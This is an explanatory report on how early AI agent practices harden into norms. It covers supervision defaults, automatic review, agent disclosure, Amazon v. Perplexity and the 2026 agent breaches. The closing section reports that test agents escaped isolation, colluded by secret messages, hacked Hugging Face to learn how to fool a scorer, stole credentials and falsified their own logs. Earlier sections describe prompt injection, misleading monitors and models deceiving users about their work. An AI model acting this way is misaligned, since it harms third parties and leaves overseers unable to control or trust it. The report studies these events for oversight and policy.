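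The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody adopts B, although B would be far better for a large group. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B could profit by paying early adopters to choose it. If each adopter's payoff stays fixed once they have chosen, this would take about 63 points, spread over the first 20 adopters. After that, B would need no subsidy. Across 100 adopters, B is worth 390 points more than A, so the owner could recover the cost. Adopters can also look ahead and choose what they expect others to choose.

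The evidence for the famous cases has also proved weak. Arthur used the QWERTY keyboard as an example of an inefficient standard and cited a report that the Dvorak layout was 35% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis traced most such claims to August Dvorak's own writings, and Dvorak had supervised the US Navy study that people often cited as proof. Other studies found that his layout had little or no advantage.

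Home video is a clear case of people reversing an early practice. Sony's Betamax format (Beta) reached the market two years before its rival, VHS, and Sanyo, Toshiba and Zenith adopted it. But its small cassette held only an hour of recording, too little for a film or a football game. Sony slowed the tape to fit two hours, and the makers of VHS then slowed theirs to fit four. Buyers quickly moved to VHS, even though Beta had a head start and the two formats had similar prices. Broadcasters, who cared more about editing and seldom swapped tapes with households, settled on Beta, so each group ended up with the format that suited it.

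Liebowitz and Margolis also cite some evidence from law. Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein studied American states' laws for limited liability companies and found that the laws tended to become uniform, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. Liebowitz and Margolis are still less confident about law than about markets, because judges build on earlier decisions and nobody can profit by selling a better rule.

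Their case is strong for anything that customers notice and will pay for. If people want an agent that asks before it spends their money, some company will sell them one. The case is weaker when agents harm people who aren't customers, such as the owner of a website they overload or a stranger whose data they leak. A developer would earn little by preventing those harms, so a better practice could be worthwhile for society as a whole even if no buyer would find it worth paying for.

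### When should an early practice stick?

These arguments suggest conditions that researchers could check for each practice, preferably before they know how it turns out.

| What to check | The practice should stick if | It should give way if |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of doing what others do | It keeps rising with adoption | It levels off, or users fall into groups that rarely deal with each other |
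| Who can switch | Many parties have to switch together | One company can switch alone |
| Who bears the harm | Outsiders | Customers who can buy something better |
| Failures | People can't easily trace them to the practice | They are obvious, and people quickly find the cause |
| A safer alternative | It is expensive or untried | A competitor already uses a cheap one that works |
| Legal status | A law requires the practice and has no review date | The practice is voluntary, or a court can find it careless |

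The conditions can conflict. Buyers of video recorders gained from owning the same format as their friends, which favoured Beta, but they also suffered from its short tapes, and each could buy VHS instead. Insecure internet protocols also hurt their users, but no user could replace them alone. The comparison suggests that being able to switch alone matters more than who bears the harm, though two cases are weak evidence.

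An authority that can make everyone switch at once may overcome even a large installed base. American railways used more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026). The Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. In Britain, Parliament settled a similar dispute with the Gauge Act of 1846.

By these criteria, a default setting in one company's agent is a weak precedent. The company can change it in an update, and customers will complain if it costs them money. It becomes a stronger precedent if employers redesign jobs around it, because going back would mean reorganising work again. The way agents present themselves to other people's websites should be harder to change, since it involves many companies and much of the harm falls on outsiders.

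Researchers could test this by listing early practices, scoring each one against the table and recording how long it lasts after a better alternative appears. If the practices scored as sticky last no longer than the others, early deployment matters much less than people who talk about precedents assume.

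## What have the first AI agents made normal in supervision and disclosure?

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposed seven practices for keeping AI agents safe and making someone answerable for the harm they do. At the time, GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks.

The paper imagines a user who tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys a plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the company running the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each can blame the others. If everyone had agreed beforehand what each party should do, it would be easier to tell who had failed, and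 a court would have something to measure carelessness against. These are the seven practices, with examples:

- Test whether the agent suits the task. A company building an agent to fix problems with Amazon's cloud service tested its information-gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. Long tasks need very reliable steps: an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time.
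- Limit its actions and require approval for important ones. A user would have to authorise a large payment that nobody could reverse.
- Give it cautious defaults. Unless told otherwise, an agent should assume that users don't want it to spend their money.
- Make its activity legible. The user can read the agent's reasoning and a ledger of its actions, and so can spot a mistaken order.
- Monitor it automatically. A second AI reads the logs that people have no time for and checks that the actions fit the user's goals.
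- Make it traceable. Before a financial transaction, a business could demand an identifier that links the agent to an accountable person.
- Make it possible to interrupt. If the user stops an agent that has sent two of five invitations to a meeting, a script prepared in advance warns the two guests that the meeting may not happen.

Shavit and colleagues did not think these practices were enough. They also worried that approval would become a "rubber stamp" if users had to give it often and quickly, and that companies would reduce monitoring to undercut each other on price. None of these practices protects an agent from attackers who try to hijack it.

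### What developers disclose

Staufer, Feng and colleagues, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. They used public information and corrections from developers, and did not test the agents themselves. They graded autonomy by the part left to the user:

| Level | User's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator, who directs the work and makes the decisions | Salesforce's tool for designing agents |
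| L2 | Collaborator, who plans and works alongside the agent | Perplexity's ordinary search |
| L3 | Consultant, who advises an agent that leads the work | An agent built with Salesforce's tool |
| L4 | Approver, who only signs off on certain steps | OpenAI's Atlas browser at its most independent |
| L5 | Observer, who watches | Perplexity's Deep Research |

Chat assistants mostly ran at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 or L5. Business agents needed close direction while someone was designing them (L1 or L2), then ran at L3 to L5, when a new email or a change in a database could start them without anyone involved. A single product can cover several levels. ChatGPT Agent answers questions and buys things through the same chat box, so users may not expect a request to have consequences outside the chat.

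Thirteen of the agents had what the AI Agent Index calls frontier levels of autonomy. Only four of those had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Tests of the underlying model don't replace such an evaluation, because an agent's tools, memory and permissions also affect how it behaves.

Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents. They found some information for the other seven, but counted such testing as documented for only three. In the eight safety fields, 56% of the entries were blank, compared with about 8% of entries in the other fields.

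A company with a blank entry may still have done testing. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None" when they had confirmed that something did not exist and "None found" when they had found nothing public. They searched only in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed documents in other languages, and they could not see private tests.

But a blank does show that a customer or regulator would have had trouble checking. It is also weak evidence that the company had no good results to report, because companies usually want people to know about good results. The developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% replied, and four made substantive comments. Some may have kept quiet to avoid helping attackers or rivals, but that is a poor reason not to confirm that a test took place.

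A completed entry can be nearly as uninformative as a blank one. HubSpot disclosed that an outside firm had tested its Breeze agents by trying to break into them, but it did not disclose the firm's methods or findings.

### How people answer permission requests

Since the Index's cutoff, OpenAI and Anthropic have published much more about how people supervise their coding agents. Claude Code used to ask before changing any file or running any command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of its permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, though a plan gives people more to disagree with.

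A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled, and 62% of users had disabled them at some point or told Claude to stop asking permission for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. By June 2026, about half the users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command.

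To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode, in which a second AI system reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic had a product to promote. But the refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Low stakes can't easily explain that fall, unless the people who clicked fastest also saw the most requests.

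Supervision also changes over months of use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that they had moved from approving each step to intervening when something went wrong. That can be sensible if the user is watching and the mistake can still be undone.

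People who review finished code show a similar trend. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of the reviewers' histories, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

General leniency and easier work are less likely explanations for the change, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during the first half of 2025 and the typical AI proposal did not get smaller. Yu and colleagues therefore favour habituation, meaning that reviewers checked less carefully over time. But they did not measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the study. Those updates may have improved the code, which would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, so the study can't show how much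 of the change was complacency. Anthropic's planted commands are stronger evidence on complacency, because approving one was always a mistake.

### Why a rival gains by asking less often

Every permission request stops the agent until someone answers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the delay with OpenAI's own use of Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage an agent can do. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, and answering them would take six hours at 30 seconds each. When a second AI reviews the 720 instead, it approves 713 and rejects 7. Codex finds a safer way to continue after 4 of the rejections, and the other 3 reach the user.

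A company that insists on human approval is selling a slower agent. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) explains that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or many run at the same time. Anthropic found that people using auto mode at its business customers submitted about 25% more code changes, though they may have been keener users to begin with.

Frequent requests for permission don't guarantee careful supervision, either. Trębacz and colleagues describe frustrated users switching to a mode with no enforced limits, or writing sweeping permission rules to avoid interruptions. One user had given Codex standing permission to launch another copy of itself with the restrictions off. A cautious company may lose these users to a rival, or they may stay and bypass its supervision.

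Their employers face the same pressure. Shavit and colleagues imagined a software company that suspects a competitor of using coding agents without supervision and does the same to avoid losing customers. Both companies end up with insecure code, though each would have preferred to go slower.

The defaults changed within months. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) still described asking about every command as "a safe default". OpenAI released its automatic reviewer as an option in April. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and small-team users of Claude Code in August and announced the same change for most Claude apps in October.

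The evidence so far suggests that auto mode was an improvement on what people were actually doing. Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so this was not an experiment, and an AI model graded the harm. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with made-up examples of dangerous behaviour. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

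Competition may even have helped, because a company that publishes a safety comparison gives its rival a reason to catch up. Anthropic paid an outside company to test its agent and OpenAI's against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. None of the 720 attempts worked on any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked on GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results. With auto mode off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so most of their resistance came from the models themselves rather than from auto mode.

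Shavit and colleagues warned that checking an agent's output with the same model could double the running cost, and their concern about price was partly right. Anthropic kept the check and stopped charging most Claude Code users for it. OpenAI ran its reviewer on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, although its own tests showed that more powerful models were better at detecting risks. Cost pressure may therefore affect the quality of the reviewer more than whether developers use one.

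A tired programmer who approves a bad command damages one project, but a trick that fools an automatic reviewer could work on thousands of customers' projects. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead its reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on automatic review to catch a model that is hiding its intentions, because the model could make a harmful request look harmless.

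### Muse and Dots

In 2026, these questions spread beyond programming to personal agents. Meta's Muse is a free consumer agent that Mark Zuckerberg has promoted as a future equal of Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Because Meta will earn money only when a purchase goes through, it will have a direct financial reason to make approval quick, which it would not have with a flat subscription.

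OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, on 29 September for subscribers to its Pro plan. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Altman said a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use the agents. Nine weeks later, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. It also announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that Dots were on by default for large organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise.

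Dots look for useful things to do without waiting for instructions, such as noticing that an internet bill has gone up or that two volunteer shifts clash. This requires access to a lot of someone's personal information. When the journalist Casey Newton tried one, it turned down a radio interview that conflicted with his schedule, answered questions from his bookkeeper and found his lease to help complete an insurance form. Dots can also sign in to websites with details from a password manager.

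According to Ortiz, users must still approve purchases made through Wallet, the feature that lets Plus subscribers in the United States buy things in ChatGPT. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot detects that a television has dropped in price since the user bought it, but starts the refund request only "once you approve".

For the apps that people connect to ChatGPT, such as email, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* sets out four levels of permission:

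- Always ask: ChatGPT asks before reading or changing anything.
- Allow read actions: it reads freely but asks before making changes.
- Allow low-risk actions: it makes low-risk changes without asking, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused.
- Allow all actions: it does anything the app supports without asking. OpenAI doesn't offer this as a standard setting for a whole account, but it may be available for individual apps.

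OpenAI's examples of riskier actions include sending an email, deleting a file, buying something and sharing health information. OpenAI says the third level "applies when no account, workspace, app, or connection policy overrides it", so it is probably the usual default. These rules cover connected apps in general. OpenAI has a separate FAQ on when a dot needs approval, so the details for Dots may differ.

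The approval request itself may include a button that allows all later low-risk actions, or even every supported action, in the same account. Users can therefore stop most requests as soon as they find them annoying. Given how programmers behaved, many people will probably do so.

Asking the user before spending money or sending a message has become a common default for agents. Futurism reported that Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, was supposed to ask before submitting an order or sending an email. OpenAI says Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, asks users to confirm high-impact actions and to watch while it works on certain websites. The French company Mistral goes further, promising in *Safety and approvals* that its Work agent will ask before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected service.

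OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a similar default for the company's workplace agents, but the person who builds an agent can change it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists "Never ask" as one of the options. Colleagues who use the agent may then depend on the builder's choice.

### Which practices have taken hold?

The counts in this table come from the Index and describe the end of 2025. The rest reflects the companies' documentation from 2026.

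| Practice proposed in 2023 | How far it has spread |
|---|---|
| Testing for the task | Little public evidence: developers published capability scores for 9 of 30 agents, and safety tests of the agent itself for fewer |
| Human approval | Common for payments and messages, but giving way to automatic review in coding |
| Cautious defaults | Mixed: Mistral's agent asks before making changes, while Perplexity's Comet browser carried on alone once started |
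| Legible activity | Partial: 10 agents showed detailed records of their actions and reasoning, and 6 showed only summaries of their reasoning |
| Automatic monitoring | Spreading fast in coding, where it is now the default for many users of Claude Code |
| Traceability | Rare: only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests to websites in a way they could verify |
| Interruption | Fairly common: 20 agents had a documented way to pause or stop, but 4 that could run autonomously had none |

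Automatic monitoring has probably spread fastest because it lets companies sell a quicker agent. Users also have good reasons to want a stop button and control over how an agent spends their money. Traceability mostly protects people other than the user, and publishing test results helps outsiders more than it helps the company that ran the tests. Both have spread slowly, as we would expect if markets do less to correct a practice when it harms people who aren't customers.

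Legible activity is harder to judge, because a record is useful only if it is true. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Shavit and colleagues had warned that an agent asked to justify itself afterwards is likely to make up its reasons. A ledger should therefore come from the software that carries out the actions, not from the model's account of them.

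A stop button, too, depends on someone noticing a problem, and people watch less closely once an agent stops asking them anything. Shavit and colleagues proposed that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. By that standard, an agent could edit a draft or change backed-up code without asking, but it should still ask before emailing a stranger, even after its user has approved a hundred emails in a row.

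## Must an AI agent say that it is one?

An online shop's owner may want to know when a visitor is an AI agent rather than a person. Developers have no settled rule about this. Staufer and colleagues' Index covers 30 agents, and for 21 of them they found no documented practice of disclosing by default, to users or anyone else, that the agent is AI. Companies that sell tools for building business agents generally left disclosure to their customers.

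In 2025, the AI search company Perplexity launched Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Perplexity chose not to identify the assistant to the websites it visited. Amazon objected, and within eight months of the launch the dispute had reached a federal appeals court.

### How a website recognises a visitor

A browser sends a short line of text called a user-agent string, which names the browser, with every request for a page. Developers can copy another browser's name, and many do. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, explains that websites used the strings to withhold features from some browsers, so the makers of new browsers borrowed the names of established ones. Chrome's string still includes "Mozilla" and "Safari", and Vivaldi, a smaller browser built on the same code as Chrome, mostly uses Chrome's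 string. Copying Chrome was therefore common before anyone put an agent in a browser.

A website can also check the visitor's IP address, the number that shows where on the internet a request comes from. If a developer publishes the addresses its agent uses, a request that carries the agent's name but comes from another address is probably fake. This doesn't help with an agent that runs on someone's laptop, because the agent uses its owner's IP address. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to detect browsing agents, notes that many of them look just like people if a website checks only the address and the string.

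Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, but obeying it is voluntary. The convention was meant for crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk, and it is unclear whether it should apply to an agent that fetches one page for one person. Perplexity argues that it shouldn't, because its assistants work "just like a human assistant". Browser Use, another company in the Index, advertises that its agent can get past systems that block bots.

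A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature from parts of each request, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Only someone who holds the private key could have produced a signature that passes this check. The signature shows whose agent sent the request, but not whether the user approved the purchase or whether an attacker has hijacked the agent.

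| Method | Weakness | The 30 agents at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Anyone can copy it | 7 had a stable published string and IP addresses to check it against; 6 used strings like Chrome's |
| robots.txt | Visitors can ignore it | The developers of 6 said that their crawlers obey it; 16 had no clear statement on how they access websites |
| Signed requests | Websites learn nothing about agents that don't sign | 1 signed: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent |

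### From the launch to the injunction

Amazon and Perplexity had already clashed in November 2024, when Perplexity was buying goods for its subscribers through its own Amazon accounts. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the companies reached a deal.

Perplexity released its Comet browser in July 2025. In August, Amazon noticed that Comet's assistant was using Amazon's store under Chrome's user-agent string and asked Perplexity to identify it. According to PPC Land, Amazon claims that a Perplexity executive replied that Comet wasn't "agentic", although the company was advertising it as agentic. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that bypassed it, and in October it made the browser free to everyone.

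Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. This chronology comes largely from Amazon. In a public reply quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity accused Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying".

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies while a case continues) against Perplexity. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had refused Perplexity permission, and a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's protected systems and delete the customer data they had collected there. Perplexity appealed the next day to the Ninth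 Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

### Who is visiting the shop?

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, calls it the first federal appeals court to consider how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents. Its reasoning went like this:

1. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and to access a computer means to enter it.
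2. "Whoever" refers to a person or an organisation. Comet's assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one who enters.
3. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. Perplexity's servers never do.
4. The user therefore accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and Perplexity does not.

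The judges read any ambiguity against liability because the same words also define a crime. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminals for using the assistant. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

At the hearing in June, Amazon's lawyer had argued that the shopping stops if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity's servers, so the user can't be acting alone. An Educated Guesswork blog post replies that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer, and the agent would then work without the connection. Amazon would probably dislike that just as much. But the post also points out a weakness in the court's approach. A developer could make a browser send requests that the user never asked for, and they would still come from the user's computer, so a request's origin doesn't reliably show who decided to send it.

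Because the judges found that Perplexity didn't access Amazon's computers, they didn't need to decide whether Comet should have identified itself. They also limited the decision to the two anti-hacking laws, Comet's particular design and the evidence so far. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote, as quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that an agent with more autonomy, or one that contacts a website directly from its developer's servers, might lead to a different result.

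On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case continues in the lower court.

Amazon may still win on other grounds, since the judges noted that it can regulate access through its terms of service. The law firm Ropes & Gray points to a discouraging precedent for Perplexity. hiQ Labs had been copying public profiles from LinkedIn, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with it on the anti-hacking law. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

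A contract claim could be more awkward, because if it is the customer who visits Amazon, the customer may also be the one breaking its terms, and few shops want to sue their customers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments added to McCarthy's post what legal risk this leaves for users. He worries that people might have to check for permission before visiting any website, but he also sees why the law might respect a refusal as clear as Amazon's.

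### The customer's assistant and the owner's rules

The best argument for Perplexity is that people choose their own tools. People don't ask a shop's permission to use a password manager or a screen reader, which reads pages aloud to blind people. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), written for that digital-rights group, Mozilla and others, warned that Amazon's theory would let websites ban such tools. It also argued that agents can compare prices across many shops and lead customers to sellers they would not have considered. Companies have used the anti-hacking law against price-comparison services for decades.

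Amazon has a commercial reason to resist. Some sellers pay to appear high in its search results, and an agent can ignore their placements. PPC Land puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Amazon also says in its complaint that it has to filter out agents' visits before billing advertisers, who pay to reach people.

But a self-interested request can be reasonable. Amazon compares Comet to food delivery apps, which work openly with restaurants and respect their decision whether to take part. Security is a stronger reason for agents to identify themselves. Researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, showed that hidden instructions on a Reddit page could make Comet give an attacker control of the user's Perplexity account and steal email from Gmail. A shop that can recognise an agent can watch it more closely, or shut out a version with a known flaw.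 If an order goes wrong, it also helps to know whether a person or a program placed it. Amazon's engineers had to analyse network traffic to tell Comet's assistant from ordinary customers, which they wouldn't have needed to do if it had used a distinct user-agent string.

The Ninth Circuit was not persuaded that Comet was causing Amazon irreparable harm. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), the judges thought that customers would blame the assistant for a bad purchase, since they had chosen to use it, and that Amazon had produced only limited evidence of a security risk.

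Whether an agent should identify itself is a separate question from whether a shop should have to let it in, but Perplexity faced both at once. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reads Amazon's letter as allowing Comet to continue if it identified itself. But Amazon's terms confine agents to the public parts of its website, where they can't use a customer's account, and Amazon had said that the identifying string would let it block the assistant. Identifying Comet would therefore have meant giving up the feature Perplexity was selling.

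Other developers face a milder version of this problem. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) tested how websites treat fifteen declared identities and found that about one in five sites refused agents that said they were AI. Most of the refusals were not stated in any published policy and disappeared when the agent claimed to be a browser. Most sites still admitted agents that disclosed, so such agents can do many tasks. But if only one developer's agent discloses, it will fail more often than its rivals' agents, and customers may never learn why.

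### Who is building an identity standard?

The main effort to identify agents is Web Bot Auth, an emerging system that builds on HTTP Message Signatures, the standard ChatGPT Agent already uses to sign its requests. According to *FP-Agent*, companies that detect bots for websites have begun to support Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, also keeps a list of verified bots.

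These intermediaries already have some power to punish. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers as Chrome and removed it from the list, according to CX Today's *Amazon Sues Perplexity for Allegedly Misusing Its AI Shopping Tool*. The accusation concerned software that collects pages for Perplexity, not Comet's shopping, and Perplexity still released Comet to everyone two months later.

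*Agent-Targeted Cloaking* found that a few intermediaries were behind the refusals it measured, and that they relied on a name nobody could verify. Cryptographic signatures would let a website admit a trusted agent without also admitting every program that used its name. But developers could still choose not to sign, which is why *FP-Agent* calls voluntary systems ineffective. An agreement by websites not to refuse agents merely for identifying themselves might encourage disclosure more than better cryptography would, though shops like Amazon would have to give up some control.

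A standard for agents can spread quickly when it helps their users. By the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 agents in the Index supported the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools and data. The protocol makes an agent more useful to its owner, whereas a signature identifying the agent mostly benefits the website.

### Did Comet set a precedent?

By the time the appeals court considered the case, people had already used Comet to shop on Amazon, so the judges had to think about users who might become liable. They also wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". If Perplexity had waited for Amazon's agreement, there would have been no shoppers to protect. This somewhat supports the idea that early deployment shapes later rules, but the central argument was about the word "whoever" in a law from the 1980s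 and would have applied equally to a browser with very few users.

The ruling may have more influence on how developers build agents. Wilson Sonsini advises them to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents visit. Comet fits that advice, but ChatGPT Agent, as the Index describes it, runs in a browser on hosted computers, so the ruling does less to protect it. ChatGPT Agent is also the only agent in the Index that signed its requests, which means the ruling could favour agents that are hard to tell from their users. The judges didn't choose that outcome, and it may not happen, since developers can also sign requests from a user's computer.

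One lawsuit can't show whether developers are following Comet's example, or what a court would have decided if a more cautious company had come first. Later editions of the Index could show whether signing becomes more common, and whether agents that run on users' own computers lag behind. Perplexity could change Comet's user-agent string in its next update, but it has little reason to as long as identifying the assistant means losing access to the largest online shop.

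## What did the agent breaches of 2026 change?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Unlike Amazon, which could work out whose agent was using its shop, Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents these were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that agents ran from start to finish. The company had already reported the attack to the police. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

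### A hacking test that escaped

OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back hidden data as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products, and the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. Most of the agents responsible ran on an unreleased research model, though some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

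OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August. The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

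The agents were trying to cheat on their tasks. Within hours they had found a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Many agents joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, while a few refused. Some also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

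The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and stole credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and used accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). The breaches also affected OpenAI's own research systems, but not its customers' data.

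When Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack against it, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to use an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

### Noticing took longer than telling

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, but the people in charge didn't realise what the agents had been using it for. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

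Hugging Face caught the intruders itself. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Two days later, an alarm went off at OpenAI, and on 20 July the company traced the attack to its own agents.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that ran the tests had left the connection open. In one case, Claude reached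 a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published harmful software that 15 real systems ran. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

These cases were less severe than OpenAI's. Each agent worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had rerun parts of the test with Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful software, and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous.

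The same assessment disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which the first search had missed. Then, in October, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. The department processed none of them.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer told the victim | When the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
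| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | From 11 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Claude breaks into three organisations | From April | 27 July, except for one it couldn't reach | 30 July |
| Claude applies for visas | One in May, 19 in August | 8 October | 9 October |

OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face one day after learning of it. Anthropic went public six days after identifying its first three cases. Most of the delay came before anyone at either company knew about the incidents. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have changed little, because it gives the company no reason to look for one.

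### Two weeks, and several weeks

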